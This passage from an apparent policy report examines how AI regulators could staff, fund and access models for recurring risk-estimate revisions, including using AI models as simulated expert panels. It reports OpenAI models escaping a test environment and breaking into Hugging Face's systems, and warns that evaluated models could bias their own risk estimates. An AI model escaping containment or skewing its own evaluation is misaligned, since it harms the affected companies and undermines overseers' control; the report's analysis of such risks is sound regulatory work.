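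CAISI in the US has the weakest foundations. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million, less than the $15 million wage bill for yearly revision. A new bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A committee approved the bill in June, but it is still at an early stage, and Congress would still have to approve the spending separately. A body that could lose its director, budget or mandate in any year would struggle to keep a quarterly timetable.

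### Access to AI systems

Staff can't produce a useful score without the right access. Through an ordinary customer account, the AI system may refuse dangerous tasks, and the account may limit the number of tokens and hide the system's reasoning. Suppose a system can solve 40% of the tasks in the toy model's test but refuses half of those. It scores 20%, and the estimated harm is $10 million instead of $20 million. Criminals who get past the refusals would do the full $20 million of harm. For strong elicitation, the regulator needs a version without refusals, large token budgets, and records of what the system did.

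The AI Office has had legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026. It can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The Office can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

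The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose models, and that providers whose models have systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Asking for documents is a sensible way to start, but the regulator also needs access to the model to update a score mapping.

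It's less clear that the AI Office can insist on testing a model before release. Stan reports that it can, but the Act generally exempts testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article about a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Enforcement was uncertain because the breach happened during testing. An incident like that should trigger a review of the loss-of-control estimates, and a regulator shouldn't have to argue about whether it may ask for the logs.

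The US relies on voluntary access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to run most tests but not to assemble a panel of experts, so the score mapping would have to be ready beforehand. A system that scored above the mapping's highest row would need either a quick extrapolation or a delay. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since the government used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much access the government gets.

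In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators on site could see a model during training and notice an incident the day it happened, which would shorten the revision lag more than any change to the paperwork. They could also start to share the company's point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, moves them to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to move sooner, because there are only a few companies to inspect, and all of them are hiring and might recruit the evaluators.

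### Sharing the work

Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about a shortage of resources. A regulator can address this directly by spending more, but it can also move some of the 96 jobs elsewhere.

The regulator could hire outside evaluators. If they did all the testing of new systems and anchors, the regulator's own staff would fall from 96 to about 73, but it would have to pay the evaluators and check their work. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel is advisory, so it would be better suited to checking a revision than to carrying one out.

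Evaluators may have conflicts of interest because developers are also their customers. Participants at the workshop thought no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that an evaluator can't win work by being lenient. Reviewers would also need to see sensitive details, such as the steps of a biological attack. Workshop participants proposed publishing the general findings and sharing the detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies.

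Sharing components between scenarios would save modelling work. If several scenarios include the same step, such as stealing a password, analysts can estimate it once and use the estimate in all of them, much as the NRC reuses a pump's failure rate. Modellers already have a common list of steps for hacking in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues note that nothing equivalent exists for biological attacks, manipulation or loss of control. However, a mistake in a shared component affects every scenario that contains it.

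Governments could also pool their testing. In the estimate, about 40 people build tests and run them on new systems. If three governments split this work equally, each would need 13 or 14 people. They wouldn't have to agree on how much risk to accept, since each could put the shared scores into its own model and apply its own limit.

Some of the groundwork for pooling tests between governments exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, and that AI safety non-profits around the world use its evaluation tools. Uuk reports that Virkkunen wants national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely, and that the EU backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. But the US opposes international regulation of AI, and the leading American companies may not want one government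 to pass their confidential results to another. Governments would most likely start by pooling tests of open-weight models, which any of them can download and test without permission.

Testers already use automation, as in METR's searches for cheating and the repair of Terminal-Bench. If automation halved the work of building and running tests, the regulator would need about 20 fewer people, or could test more systems or scaffolds with the same staff. Automation would not reduce the staff or money needed for access, objections or lawsuits.

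### Can AI models stand in for the experts?

Replacing human experts with AI models could reduce the staff needed to re-estimate parameters, which is the largest task that grows with every revision. Suppose a regulator used human panels for one revision a year and panels simulated by AI models for the other three, and the simulated panels took 20 person-weeks per risk instead of 80. Re-estimation would then need 9.5 people instead of 21.8.

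Few experts in hacking or biology also know recent AI well, and SaferAI could recruit enough specialists for only one of its scenarios. Professional forecasters could fill some of the gaps. Workshop participants thought that well-calibrated generalists might match specialists on certain questions, but doubted they would on very technical ones, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

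There is encouraging evidence that simulated experts can capture patterns, but only weak evidence that their absolute values are accurate. Jackson and colleagues cite recent work in which AI models' risk estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. They also cite a study by Quarks and colleagues in which simulated experts gave coherent and directionally plausible estimates of cyber risk, though nobody has established how accurate those estimates are. Capstick and colleagues' AutoElicit method uses AI models to produce starting estimates for statistical models, and human experts can then improve these estimates by adding what they know in ordinary language. Capstick and colleagues tested the method on well-defined problems such as clinical classification, which are easier to specify than a criminal's chance of success. Selby and colleagues found that AI models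 gave informative estimates, but that these favoured situations common in the training data and differed between models.

Simulated experts' estimates can correlate closely with human experts' estimates and still differ greatly from them. Suppose human experts put the chance of a successful attack at 2%, 4% and 8% for systems that score 20%, 40% and 60%, and simulated experts put it at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The correlation is perfect, but for a system that scores 40% the estimated harm falls from $20 million to $5 million. SaferAI's simulated experts also gave much lower estimates than its human experts. This doesn't show that the human experts were right, because they disagree among themselves on these questions and there are no past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

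The more fundamental objection is that the systems being assessed, or closely related ones, would help set their own risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI models' estimates could become systematically biased as the models become more capable and more aware of evaluations. This could happen even without scheming, because a developer might have trained its model to sound reassuring about AI, or the training data might contain mostly optimistic articles. Developers would also learn that the wording of public documents can affect an official estimate.

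A regulator can reduce the problem but not solve it. It could use AI models from several developers, exclude each from judging its own developer's systems, and hide the name of the system being judged. It could also ask humans to answer a sample of the same questions. If each expert had 50 judgements to make, a human panel might make ten of them. If the panel's answers were on average 2.5 times as high as the simulated ones, the regulator could multiply the other 40 simulated answers by 2.5. An average correction would not work if a model understated only the most dangerous steps, so the sample should always include the parameters that affect the result most.

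Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated experts than of human ones, even where the simulations forecast as well as people do. A developer whose system failed the limit would argue in court that a rival's chatbot had supplied the figures. For now, simulated panels seem most useful between human rounds, to identify which parameters have probably changed and should be reviewed by experts. If simulated panels are used to set binding values at all, those values should apply only for a short period, with a human round already scheduled.

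### Dependence on developers

Many of these savings would make the regulator rely more on the companies it supervises. Developers already control the AI systems and the usage logs, and they employ many of the people who understand both. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reports, and the AI Security Institute has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Such arrangements give governments knowledge they couldn't get otherwise. But a company can withdraw its cooperation, so officials may hesitate before publishing a high risk estimate.

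Money creates the same difficulty. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. If the laboratory's experiments later supplied parameters for an official risk model, two of the developers subject to the model would have helped pay for the evidence. The nuclear industry also funds the NRC, but through compulsory fees that a plant's owner can't reduce because it dislikes a result. An AI regulator could fund its model with a similar fee. Six large developers would each owe $4 million a year to cover the $24 million in staff costs.

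Automated testing and simulated experts also make a regulator dependent on AI developers, because they run on the developers' products. During the 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a regulator that had built its test software around either model would have lost more than half the time available for a one-month revision. Keeping a second supplier and running an open-weight model on its own computers would protect it from such shutdowns, though its tools would be somewhat weaker.

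A regulator's dependence on AI companies is hardest to reduce in staffing. The regulator wants people who have worked at the leading companies, and those companies want people who know how the regulator tests. The regulator could bar employees from joining a developer they have recently assessed, but each such rule makes a lower-paid job less attractive. A one-year ban with partial pay might be a workable compromise. If a fifth of the 20 people who re-estimate the parameters left for industry each year, paying each of them half of a $200,000 salary would cost $400,000 a year, or less than 2% of the wage bill for quarterly revision.
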